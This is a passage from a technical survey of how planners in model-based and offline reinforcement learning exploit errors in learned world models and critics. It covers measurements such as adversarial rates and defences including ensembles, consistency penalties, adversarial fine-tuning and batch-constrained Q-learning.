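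At γ = 0.99, the bound allows the least loss with model rollouts of about 11 steps if ε_m is 90% of ε_π, and about 70 steps if it is half. If ε_m exceeds ε_π, the best choice is k = 0, which means not using the model. The first version of the bound always recommended k = 0 because it assumed an error of at least 2ε_π on the current policy's states. Janner's team then measured how much the error grows as the policy changes. It grew more slowly for models trained on more data, which justifies some use of the model. The bound is still not a realistic estimate of the loss, because with ε_π = 0.1 and k = 0 it allows a loss of 2,000R, while the whole return cannot exceed 100R.

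On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. With 200-step rollouts, the model was still fairly accurate but the policy learned less well. With 500-step rollouts, the predictions were too inaccurate to be useful.

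Janner and colleagues also tested for exploitation by running trained Hopper policies in both the model and the real environment. The returns were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. If a policy were exploiting the model, the model would overestimate its return. However, their agent kept collecting data and retraining the model, and later researchers found that short rollouts cause their own problems when the dataset is fixed.

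### A penalty for unfamiliar plans

A stronger search may exploit an ensemble's errors even when a weaker one does not. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, tested this by planning with Adam, an optimizer normally used to train networks. This method calculates how a small change to each action would alter the predicted return, then adjusts all the actions to raise it. Attackers use similar calculations to alter an image until a classifier mislabels it.

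Boney's team trained three PETS ensembles on the half-cheetah for 300 episodes each, then ran five test episodes with each ensemble and planner. The table gives the average returns, with and without a penalty for unfamiliar plans.

| Planner | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 ± 2,865 | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | Failed | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

Without the penalty, Adam chose actions that drove the simulator into unstable states. CEM worked, but its plans' predicted rewards also differed from the real ones. The penalty seems to have helped CEM, although the spread in results is larger than the gain. Neither planner exploited the model on Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole. A Cartpole plan contains only 25 numbers, compared with 180 for the half-cheetah (six joints over 30 steps), so the search has fewer ways to exploit the model's errors.

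Boney and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated chemical reactor. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour without exceeding a pressure limit. They trained a model on about half a million steps and used Adam to plan 300 steps, or 30 hours, ahead. The plan moved the valves abruptly, and when they ran it, the pressure exceeded the limit, although the model had predicted that it would not. The reactor has only three valves, but planning them over 300 steps meant choosing 900 numbers, more than on the half-cheetah.

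The penalty comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network that Boney's team trained on the same recordings as the world model. Training adds random noise to short stretches of states and actions, and the network learns to recover the originals. For a noisy input x, the ideal output is

g(x) = x + σ² · ∇ log p(x)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p(x) is the density of the noisy recordings around x. The gradient ∇ log p(x) points to where recordings are more common. The planner then maximizes

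predicted return − α · sum of ‖g(x) − x‖² over the plan

and the constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the recordings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has the same standard deviation. The ideal network moves every input halfway to 0. An input of 1 has a penalty of 0.25, and an input of 4 has a penalty of 4.

With the penalty, the reactor reached its target in about ten hours, much faster than under the hand-designed controllers that had produced the recordings.

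A planner might also exploit errors in the penalty network. Boney's team recognized this danger but argued that it does not apply to their method, because a denoising network learns the gradient of the log density directly. That argument is not fully convincing, because their experiments added the squared error itself to the objective, and a planner can look for inputs where that error is wrongly small. Even an ideal denoiser would not penalize a plan midway between two equal clusters of recordings, because the density is level there and the correction is zero.

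Gradients do not always make exploitation worse, to judge from the comparison in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*.

### The ball that went through the cup

Lutter and colleagues trained world models on a fixed dataset, so the agent could not learn from its mistakes. The dataset contained 500 episodes recorded from a model-free agent at five stages of its training. The researchers planned with a variant of CEM and, as a control, ran the same planner with the true simulator in place of the model.

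For every decision, they compared the planner's predicted reward with the reward the agent received. With the true simulator, the planner rarely overestimated the reward. With a learned model it often did, and on the humanoid, the most complex robot, it did at nearly every step. Some plans made the humanoid float in mid-air in the learned physics.

Another task is to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The planner often tried to push the ball in through the bottom of the cup. The models reproduced collisions between ball and cup when given ordinary action sequences. They failed to predict a collision only when the planner searched for high-scoring actions and found a sequence that triggered the error. The search was small, with a single round of 200 candidates at each decision.

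A more accurate model did not reliably give better plans. Training the models to predict more steps ahead kept lowering their prediction error, but beyond a certain number of steps the planner got less reward on the ball task and on a task where a finger spins an object. The ball task worked only with time steps of about 1/25 of a second, although the prediction error was about ten times higher than with steps of 1/50 of a second. The exact path of the ball after a bounce hardly matters as long as the predicted ball never passes through the cup.

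Larger ensembles raised the reward, and on the ball task an ensemble of deterministic networks doubled it. The gains beyond five networks were small, and the planner still exploited the ensemble. Lutter's team concluded that neither a good fit to the data nor an ensemble is enough, and suggested including the planner in the model's training to target the errors a planner would find.

### Restricting the planner

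Another approach is to limit the planner's search rather than change the model. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) compare the problem to ordinary overfitting. A planner that can choose among very many policies is more likely to find one that scores well because of the model's errors, but a planner with only a few to choose from may miss the policy that works best in the real environment. They tested three restrictions on the search.

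- **A lower discount factor.** The planner uses a smaller γ than the task does. At γ = 0 it considers only the immediate reward, so errors about where an action leads cannot affect its choice. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues had analysed this idea in 2015.
- **Random slips.** The planner looks for the policy that does best if a random action replaces the chosen one with probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.5, the chosen action happens 75% of the time, and a trick that needs ten exact actions works in only about 6% of attempts.
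- **A smaller policy network.** A network with fewer units can represent fewer policies.

Arumugam's team tested the discount factor and the random slips on 1,000 datasets from randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. They estimated each model from 5 to 50 short runs of random behaviour. Intermediate settings worked best for both methods. As more data improved the model, the best discount factor rose and the best slip probability, ε, fell.

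One study tested the effect of policy network size on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently. The researchers trained a world model on 40,000 episodes, then used it to train policy networks with 1 to 2,000 hidden units. Larger networks scored higher in the model, but in the real game, scores fell once the network had more than about 250 units.

The best setting depends on how good the model is, which is unknown during planning. Finding that setting takes trials in the real environment, as with the temperature in Doom.

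### Correction through new data

An agent that keeps learning online can correct some of the errors that affect its choices, because acting on them produces the data needed to fix them. Suppose a half-cheetah's model predicts a return of 3 for diving forward and 1 for its usual trot, and the real returns are 0 and 1. The agent dives, falls over and records what happened. After retraining, the model's prediction for diving drops, and the agent goes back to trotting. Arumugam and colleagues describe older research that relies on this process deliberately, with agents that seek out promising but poorly known parts of the environment and update their models there.

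The correction works mainly for overestimates. If the half-cheetah could earn a return of 2 by galloping, but the model predicts 0.5, the agent may never try galloping and so never learn that the prediction is wrong. Boney and colleagues list this among the open problems of planning with learned models.

Some defences against exploitation also reduce the exploration that corrects the model. Kurutach and colleagues ran a version of ME-TRPO that used the policy's real return to decide when to stop each round of policy training, but other versions did better. They explain that the check was too cautious, so the agent explored too little and its model stayed poor. When Boney's team used their penalty throughout training, the half-cheetah learned to run within a couple of episodes, but it stopped improving after about ten and never performed as well as PETS. Adding random noise to its actions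 raised its later performance.

New data alone did not solve the problem either. The agent whose Swimmer policies got worse with a single network collected 3,000 new steps in every round. Retraining corrects the error that the last policy exploited, but the next policy may exploit another. Each correction also requires a failure in the true environment, which is harmless in MuJoCo but expensive on a physical robot or in a chemical plant. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues accepted such failures when they refitted their video model for robot arms.

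## Goal-reaching planners on latent world models

The planners in the previous section worked from exact joint angles and speeds, and a reward function scored every step. Many newer planners have only a camera image and an image of the desired result. Their world models learn from recordings without rewards, so one model can serve many goals. Boney and colleagues showed in 2019 that planning for longer on a learned model can lower the real return while the predicted return stays high. Planners that work from images have the same problem, and Tian and colleagues measured how often it occurs.

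### Planning towards a goal image

DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM are latent world models that plan in much the same way. CEM searches for action sequences whose predicted final features are close to those of the goal image. With the settings released for DINO-WM and LeWM, each sequence contains 25 actions, divided into five blocks of five. Besides its encoder, each model has a predictor network, which takes the current features and the first block and predicts the features after those five actions. It then does the same for each remaining block, starting from its last prediction.

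The models differ mainly in how they obtain their features. *DINO-WM* (2024) uses a frozen encoder and trains only the predictor. LeWM trains both together, which risks collapse, where the encoder gives every image the same features and the predictions are perfect but useless. LeWM prevents this with a training term that pushes the features towards a normal distribution. PLDM, another model in the experiments below, uses several terms to prevent collapse.

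Some experiments replace CEM with model predictive path integral control (MPPI). MPPI also draws random action sequences, but instead of keeping the best 30, it averages all of them, giving far more weight to those with a low cost. With either method, the agent may replan after carrying out some or all of the plan. Most benchmarks report success with replanning, so their results do not show how often a single search ends in a bad plan.

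The distance between features can mislead a planner even if every prediction is correct. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that accurate prediction does not determine which of two goals is closer. Stretching the features along one axis and adjusting the predictor to match keeps every prediction correct but can reverse the order of the distances. In TwoRoom, where the agent has to go through a door to reach the other room, a point just behind the wall is near in space but many steps away. Sommer and Schilling replaced the distance with a critic that estimates the number of steps left, and CEM's success on LeWM rose from 84% to 100% for goals 25 steps away and from 13% to 73% for goals 100 steps away. But on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to take a given pose, the critic lowered CEM's success from 98.7% to 88%.

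Tian and colleagues compute the cost twice to separate prediction errors from a poor distance measure. The predicted cost uses the features the model predicts for the end of the plan, and the true cost applies the same formula to the image the simulator produces when the agent carries out the plan. A gap between the two can only come from the prediction.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

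On Wall, another task with two rooms and a door, CEM with DINO-WM solved 56% of problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30, and 28% when Tian's team let the search run for 60. LeWM's success rate fell less, from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm has to move a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom. On all three tasks, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 during the search.

These averages hide how many problems the planner solves and then loses. On Wall, at least one of the 30 plans solved 122 of the 148 problems, or 82%. The final plan solved only 58 of them. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal and it fails when executed, and they define the adversarial rate of a planner as

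adversarial rate = (problems that some iteration's plan solves and the final plan fails) / (problems that some iteration's plan solves)

For Wall this is 64/122, or 52%. The test requires no training and no change to the planner, but it does need a simulator or a real robot because it carries out 30 plans for each problem. Tian and colleagues ran it on thirteen combinations of model, task and planner.

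| Task | Planner | World model | Lost by the final plan, out of those solved at some iteration | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
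| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Seven combinations lose between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and Tian and colleagues say that these planners need repair. The other six lose at most 8%. The seven include both planners and all three models, so the larger losses are not specific to one planner or model. The task seems to matter more. All four combinations on Wall are among the seven, while the loss rate on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, is low with every model.

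The line between 14% and 8% fits a gap in these results, but Tian's team found the same two groups when they retested ten of the combinations on a separate set of problems, with rates above 10% in one group and below 8% in the other.

The rate is an imperfect measure of exploitation. A problem counts as solved if any one of 30 plans works, so a lucky early plan later counts as a loss. The rate also excludes the 26 Wall problems that no iteration solved, although the model may have overrated plans there from the start.

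Keeping the best-scoring plan from the whole search, instead of the last one, would not have worked here. On every problem where the failing final plan could be compared with the earlier plan that succeeded (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube), the final plan had the lower predicted cost.

### Clipping, detectors and a longer search

Some of the adversarial plans on Wall contain actions larger than any in the training data, so Tian and colleagues tried clipping every sampled action to the recorded range. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 52% and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On TwoRoom, the adversarial rate fell from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 77% to 70%. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions had been out of range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% and success fell from 64% to 61%. The adversarial plans on Cube consist of ordinary actions in an order that the model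 mispredicts, so limiting individual actions cannot exclude them.

They then looked for a score that could tell adversarial plans from plans that work. They graded each score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
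| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other tests for unfamiliar inputs | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the recorded range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

None of these is reliable. The predicted cost fails because CEM has already driven it down for every plan. The distance to the training data fails because the goal image has the features of an ordinary camera image, and the search pulls the last predicted state towards them. The end of the plan therefore resembles the training data whether or not the robot would reach the goal. The predicted end was as close to the training data as a real frame for all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and for 95% of those on Cube. The error is in how the model links actions to predicted states, so a test of the states alone will not detect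 it.

Changing the amount of search did not help much either. With three times as many candidates per iteration, CEM solved 45% of the problems on Wall and 59% on Cube, neither significantly different from its usual result. Stopping early worked better on Wall. When Tian's team chose the stopping point on separate problems, the planner reached its peak of 56%. That is still far below the 82% of problems that at least one iteration solved, because the best iteration to stop at varies by problem.

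### The wrong positions in the Wall recordings

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error in the released data. DINO-WM receives the agent's recorded position as well as the camera image. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, so its predicted position changes half as much as it should. If the actions in a plan add up to 10, the real agent moves 20 units while the predicted position moves 10. The planner can therefore choose actions that are much too large and still get a low cost. The model's validation loss was normal, as expected when the held-out recordings contain the same mistake.

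Fine-tuning the model on positions corrected with the simulator raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 82% and lowered the adversarial rate to 5%. Reading the positions from the images instead gave 85% success and a 3% adversarial rate. The gain came from the corrections rather than the extra training. On a set of 50 problems, fine-tuning on corrected positions reached 84% success, while the same fine-tuning on uncorrected positions reached only 42%.

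Tian's team also tried an ensemble on Wall, training four more predictors and ranking plans lower when the five networks disagreed. Success rose to 61%. All five networks had learned from the same wrong positions, so they probably shared the error.

The worst results in the table of adversarial rates are therefore due in large part to one faulty dataset. But LeWM learns only from images, so wrong positions cannot explain its 47% on Reacher or 16% on Cube.

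### Reading the actions back from the predicted states

A plan has something that a detector can check without trusting the predicted ending, namely the actions themselves. A predictor works forwards, from a state and an action to the next state. An inverse dynamics model works backwards and infers the action from two consecutive states. Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026), in *ACID*, train such a network on the recordings and use it while the planner searches. For each candidate plan, it infers an action from every pair of consecutive predicted states, and the program compares this with the action in the plan. A large difference means that, judging by the recordings, the planned action would not have produced the predicted movement. The average squared difference becomes an extra cost:

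total cost = goal cost + w · consistency cost

CEM only ranks candidates, so a penalty affects the search only to the extent that it varies between them. That variation depends on the model, the task and the iteration, and in Seo and colleagues' tests with LeWM the best fixed weight w differed between tasks. They recompute the weight at each iteration as w = λ · σ_goal / σ_consistency, where each σ is the standard deviation of that cost over the current candidates. With λ = 0.07, the value used for LeWM, the standard deviation of the weighted penalty is always 7% of the goal cost's.

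In *ACID*, the added penalty improved the average result for every model and task. With LeWM, success rose from 70% to 74% on Cube, from 76% to 88% on Reacher and from 96% to 100% on PushT. With PLDM, the gains were 10, 14 and 4 points. The even percentages suggest 50 episodes per task, in which case a 4-point gain would be two episodes. With DINO-WM, the average distance between a rope's final shape and its target fell from 1.38 to 0.56, but over only ten test cases. On real recordings of outdoor navigation, path error fell by about 2%. The penalty also reduced computation on Reacher, where CEM with the penalty and 30 candidates did at least as well as CEM with 300 candidates and no penalty.

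Seo and colleagues state that the method assumes two consecutive observations identify the action between them. Tian and colleagues object that this fails for models that predict one state per block of five actions. For example, an agent on a line that moves 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 ends up in the same place as one that moves 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. A network given only the start and end states cannot distinguish the two blocks, and if it is trained to minimize squared error, it predicts the average, here five 1s. The block 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 then gets a penalty of 4² + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20, even though the world model predicted its outcome correctly.

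The squared error for a block of k actions splits into two parts:

‖g − a‖² = (1/k) · (sum of g − sum of a)² + ‖g′ − a′‖²

Here a is the planned block, g is the block the network infers, and a prime marks a block whose mean has been subtracted. In the example the sums agree, so the whole penalty of 20 comes from the second part, which no network could avoid. In Tian and colleagues' test on TwoRoom, a network that inferred the sum of each block explained 96% of the variance in the sums on held-out data. A network that inferred the individual actions did no better than always guessing their mean, and a version with more than twenty times the parameters did hardly any better.

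Their method, the round-trip check, therefore compares only sums.

1. A small network learns from the recordings to infer the sum of five actions from the features before and after them.
2. During planning, the world model rolls out each candidate as usual.
3. For each of the five blocks, the network infers the sum from the two predicted states, and the program subtracts the sum of the planned actions.
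4. The average of the squared differences is the residual r.
5. CEM or MPPI ranks the candidates by predicted cost + β · (σ_cost / σ_r) · r, with the same kind of rescaling that Seo and colleagues use.

The check only has to change the order of the candidates, so it doesn't need to identify bad plans with certainty. Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a residual of 3, and a plan that works has a predicted cost of 0.5 and a residual of 1. If the residual has a weight of 0.3, the totals are 1.0 and 0.8, and the planner picks the working plan. With a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.4 and 0.6, and it picks the adversarial plan. Tian and colleagues chose β from four values on about 50 separate problems per task.

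### Results of the round-trip check

The table shows the share of problems CEM solved, using DINO-WM on Wall and LeWM on Cube and TwoRoom. The middle row gives the results of checking single actions, as *ACID* does, but with Tian's network.

| Planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom | Wall, replanning | Cube, replanning | TwoRoom, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
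| CEM, single actions | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| CEM, sums of blocks | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

On Wall without replanning, the check nearly doubled success and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. That is not significantly worse than the result for the model with corrected positions, and using the check does not require knowing that the positions were wrong. The network trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and added 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time, respectively.

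Replanning leaves fewer failures for the check to fix. On Wall, the released procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, just before CEM's plans start to get worse, and lets the agent plan again after a failure. The check raised success there by only one point, although 66% of first plans succeeded with it, against 54% without it. On Cube, it still raised success from 70% to 81%.

To find out why the check works, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall and measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. With CEM alone, the share was 85% at iteration 10 and 44% at iteration 20, so later in the search CEM was choosing mostly among prediction errors. With the check, the share was still 80% at iteration 20.

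The other planners with high adversarial rates also improved. MPPI on JEPA-WM went from 56% to 94% on Wall, and MPPI on DINO-WM from 24% to 55%. On Reacher the gain was small, from 37% to 41%. Tian and colleagues point out that the arm's joint torques have more complicated effects than the movements in the other tasks, so the sum of the torques may predict the outcome less well.

The check did not significantly improve planners with low adversarial rates, and sometimes seemed to hurt them. Success fell from 67% to 52% with JEPA-WM on PushT, and from 100% to 92% with DINO-WM on PointMaze. When the model already predicts plans well, penalizing them can only push the search away from good ones, so it makes sense to measure the adversarial rate before using a penalty.

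The planner can exploit the check itself. When the search on Wall ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%. Since CEM minimizes the residual along with the predicted cost, a longer search may find plans that score well on both networks and still fail. Success showed no clear decline on Cube or TwoRoom.

Other researchers build a similar test into world-model training. *FICReg* trains an inverse dynamics model on real transitions, freezes it, and uses it to check whether the predictor's outputs still reflect the actions. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the predictor to compare the recorded action with alternatives, and reports better planning than LeWM alone and a smaller gap to the real outcome. However, making actions easy to read from the features is not enough for good planning.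 *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) compares two models that score about equally on this measure and finds that one solves fewer PushT problems.

### Adversarial fine-tuning for gradient planners

Planning with gradients, as Boney and colleagues did with Adam, needs far fewer rollouts than CEM. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studied why it works badly on DINO-WM. On 50 unseen problems in PointMaze, where a ball must roll through a maze, they tracked the true cost minus the predicted cost during the search. The gap grew steadily for the gradient planner and stayed close to zero for CEM. They concluded that CEM appears more robust to model errors.

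Tian and colleagues dispute that the finding by Agrawal's team holds in general. Their own test on PointMaze also gave CEM an adversarial rate of 0%, but the finding did not carry over to Wall.

Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of fine-tuning the model. Online World Modeling follows Ha and Schmidhuber's advice to record the trained agent and learn from the recordings. The gradient planner makes plans in the model, the simulator executes them, and the model trains on the actual outcomes. Adversarial World Modeling needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, with features z, action a and next features z′, it works as follows.

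1. Add a small random change to every number in z and a.
2. Calculate how the model's prediction error would respond to a further change in each number.
3. Move each number a fixed distance in the direction that makes the error larger, but never beyond a set limit from its original value.
4. Train the predictor to output z′ from the altered z and a.

The training target is still the original z′, although a slightly different action would have had a slightly different result. The procedure therefore makes the predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input, without teaching the model any new physics. In Agrawal's plots of the cost around an expert's plan, many of the false dips disappeared after fine-tuning. If the limit is too large, planning gets worse.

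The table gives the percentage of problems solved with replanning, for 50 problems per task.

| Task | Gradient planner | After training on the planner's own rollouts | After adversarial fine-tuning | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

With adversarial fine-tuning, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. On PointMaze and Reacher, with 50 problems, its differences from CEM could be chance, but its gains over the untreated gradient planner are too large for that. The same fine-tuning also improved LeWM's results from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

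Training on the planner's own rollouts helped only in PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues infer that missing data was not the main cause of the gap and that more data alone would not fix gradient planning, because the cost surface stayed as jagged as before. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, since the model made only one pass over the 500 to 6,000 new rollouts.

### A trained planner and its missed grasps

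Sommer and Schilling had more success with retraining. Their planner, RP1, is a small network. It receives the current plan, a critic's estimate of the steps left after that plan, and the gradient of the estimate, and outputs a change to the plan. After eight rounds of changes, the agent carries out the plan. RP1 needs 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM.

RP1 learns only from imagined plans. The world model stays frozen, and training adjusts the planner's weights to lower the critic's estimate at the end of each predicted rollout. The Doom controller was misled by the same kind of search over weights, and RP1's search also found model errors. In the failures on Cube with LeWM, Sommer and Schilling saw the arm close its gripper next to the cube while the model predicted that the cube was now attached to the arm. A better search could not have avoided these failures, because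 the model predicted successful grasps.

Sommer and Schilling corrected the world model with a method that goes back to Sutton's 1991 Dyna agent. They ran the trained planner for 3,600 episodes in the simulator and mixed these episodes, including the failures, equally with the original expert recordings. They then fine-tuned the model for one pass through the mixture and retrained the planner on the new model. Unlike the repair from human preferences described earlier, this method needs real outcomes, which the simulator supplied here.

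The table shows the results for goals 25 steps away. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these episodes, so Sommer and Schilling also report an adjusted score, (success − 56) / (100 − 56), which is 0 for doing nothing and 100% for succeeding in every one.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
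| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

With PLDM, the share of failed episodes fell from 14.7% to 6.7%. In LeWM, the missed grasps that counted as successes became much rarer. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds of retraining and reported whichever did better on separate validation problems. For LeWM that was the first round, since the second gave no further gain (92.75% against 93%). For PLDM it was the second, which raised the validation result from 83.25% to 90.33%.

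RP1 also depended on the simulator to select its planner and critic. Sommer and Schilling saved both at intervals during training and chose the best pair by running them in the simulator, which took 43,200 episodes for each combination of task, model and distance. In six of the ten combinations, the chosen planner was the earliest one saved, after 2,000 of a possible 12,000 training steps. This would be expected if longer training led the planner to exploit the model, although ties also went to the shorter run. A robot without a simulator would have no easy way to make that choice.

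The two retraining experiments had to correct different errors. In one, the model predicted that the gripper was holding a cube it had missed, which recordings of missed grasps directly contradict. In Agrawal's tests, the gradient planner got stuck on a jagged cost surface, and one pass over new data did not smooth it. Sommer and Schilling also retrained the planner on the corrected model, so it could learn different behavior. They say that retraining reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it, and that nobody yet knows how to predict when exploitation will return.

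## Critics trained on a fixed dataset

Sommer and Schilling could correct their world model because a simulator let them run the trained planner and record its missed grasps. Such trials are often impossible. A hospital has records of past treatments and a factory has logs from an old controller, but neither will let a half-trained agent experiment. The goal of offline reinforcement learning is to learn a good policy from a fixed dataset like these, with no further interaction.

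Many offline methods need no world model. They train a critic on the recorded transitions, together with a policy that picks actions the critic rates highly. This exposes them to the critic's errors instead of a world model's.

### How a maximum inflates a critic

The Bellman target takes a maximum over the critic's estimates, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse. If ten next actions are all worth 0 and the critic's errors are independent and standard normal, the highest estimate averages 1.54, and at γ = 0.99 the target is about 1.52 too high on average. Thrun and Schwartz analysed this effect, known as overestimation bias, in 1993.

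Bootstrapping makes the bias larger than in a single choice, because the maximum at each earlier state adds another 1.54. If new errors of the same size arise at every state and every update, the bias b settles at about 152, the solution of b = 0.99 · (b + 1.54). With rewards of at most 1 per step, no true return could exceed 100. Real critics are usually less biased than this, because their errors shrink as data accumulate and one action is often clearly the best.

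Van Hasselt proposed a remedy, Double Q-learning, in 2010. It trains two critics, A and B, on different parts of the agent's experience. To update A, the program lets A pick the next action and B value it:

y = r + γ · Q_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action that Q_A rates highest in s′

If the two critics' errors are independent, B is no more likely to overrate a*, the action A picks, than any other action, so B's estimate of a* is right on average. The target can still be somewhat too low, because A sometimes fails to pick the best action.

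When both critics are neural networks that learn from the same stored experience, their errors are far from independent. TD3, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger published in 2018, therefore uses the lower of the two estimates for the action a′ that the policy would take:

y = r + γ · min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

When the target uses the lower of two critics' estimates, it is too high only if both critics overestimate the action's value, but it tends to be too low. If the critics' errors are independent and standard normal, the lower estimate is 0.56 below the true value on average. Underestimates do less harm because a policy favors actions that the critics overestimate and avoids those they underestimate. SAC, which MBPO uses to train its policy, takes the same minimum.

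### An action that nobody tried

These remedies were designed for agents that keep collecting data and can therefore correct their overestimates, as the half-cheetah did after diving forward. An agent trained on a fixed dataset can't correct its overestimates this way because it collects no new data.

An example with one state and two actions shows the consequence. The dataset contains only the first action, which always earns 0 and leads back to the same state, so its true value is 0. The critic's initial estimate for the second action happens to be 1. The discount factor is 0.99.

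1. The target for the recorded action is 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so training raises its value to 0.99.
2. The untried action appears in no transition, so no update ever changes its estimate of 1.
3. The policy compares 1 with 0.99 and picks the untried action.

Every reward in the dataset is 0, yet the critic predicts a return of about 1 for both actions. More recordings of the first action would not change this. The recorded next state is correct, so the error does not depend on a faulty dynamics model.

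*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) proves the same result for critics that store a separate value for each state and action. Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the correct values for an altered environment, in which any unrecorded action ends the run and gives a reward equal to the critic's initial estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

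In a neural network, unlike in a table, updating one action's value also shifts the values of similar actions. Suppose the network's estimate for the untried action stays 1.1 times its estimate for the recorded one. The target for the recorded action is then 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 times its current value. If each update moves the estimate all the way to its target, both values are multiplied by 1.089 each time and grow about 5,000-fold after 100 updates. Both values grow whenever the ratio between the two estimates exceeds 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Below that ratio, they shrink towards 0, which is the correct value for the recorded action.

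### Learning from another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a method older than TD3 that trains a policy network to maximize the output of a single critic. One DDPG agent controlled the robot and recorded its experience. A second agent, with its own random starting weights, learned only from the recordings.

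| Dataset | How the first agent recorded it | What happened to the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | One million steps of training, with large random noise added to every action for variety | Did worse than the first agent, with highly unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | One million steps with the usual small noise, while both agents trained on the recordings at the same time | Did much worse than the first agent in every trial, with diverging value estimates |
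| Imitation | One million steps by a fully trained expert | Soon took actions the expert never took, and failed to learn as its value estimates diverged |

They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. To check the value estimates, they started from 100 recorded states and actions, ran the second agent's policy to the end of the episode, and summed the discounted rewards.

The concurrent dataset gives the clearest evidence. The two agents ran the same algorithm on the same transitions. They differed only in their starting weights and in that the first agent chose the actions. The first agent's value estimates stayed stable because it tried the actions it overrated, whereas the second agent could not test the ones it overrated.

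Actions missing from the dataset are the main cause of extrapolation error, but Fujimoto and colleagues list two others. When outcomes are random, a few recordings of an action may misrepresent its average result. The training loss also gives most weight to situations common in the data, which may be rare under the new policy.

Offline learning sometimes works. In two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, DDPG learned from only 5,000 steps of random behaviour. These tasks allow few actions, so random behaviour covers most of them.

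### Choosing only among familiar actions

Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), the defence that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, restricts the search to actions that resemble the recorded ones.

1. A generative network G learns from the dataset which actions tend to occur in each state.
2. In a given state, the program draws ten actions from G.
3. A second network, ξ, may adjust each action by at most a small amount Φ, so as to raise its estimated value.
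4. The policy takes the adjusted action that the critic rates highest.

The critics' training uses the same ten candidates. For each one, the target mixes the lower and the higher of two critics' estimates:

y = r + γ · max over candidates of [ 0.75 · min(Q₁, Q₂) + 0.25 · max(Q₁, Q₂) ]
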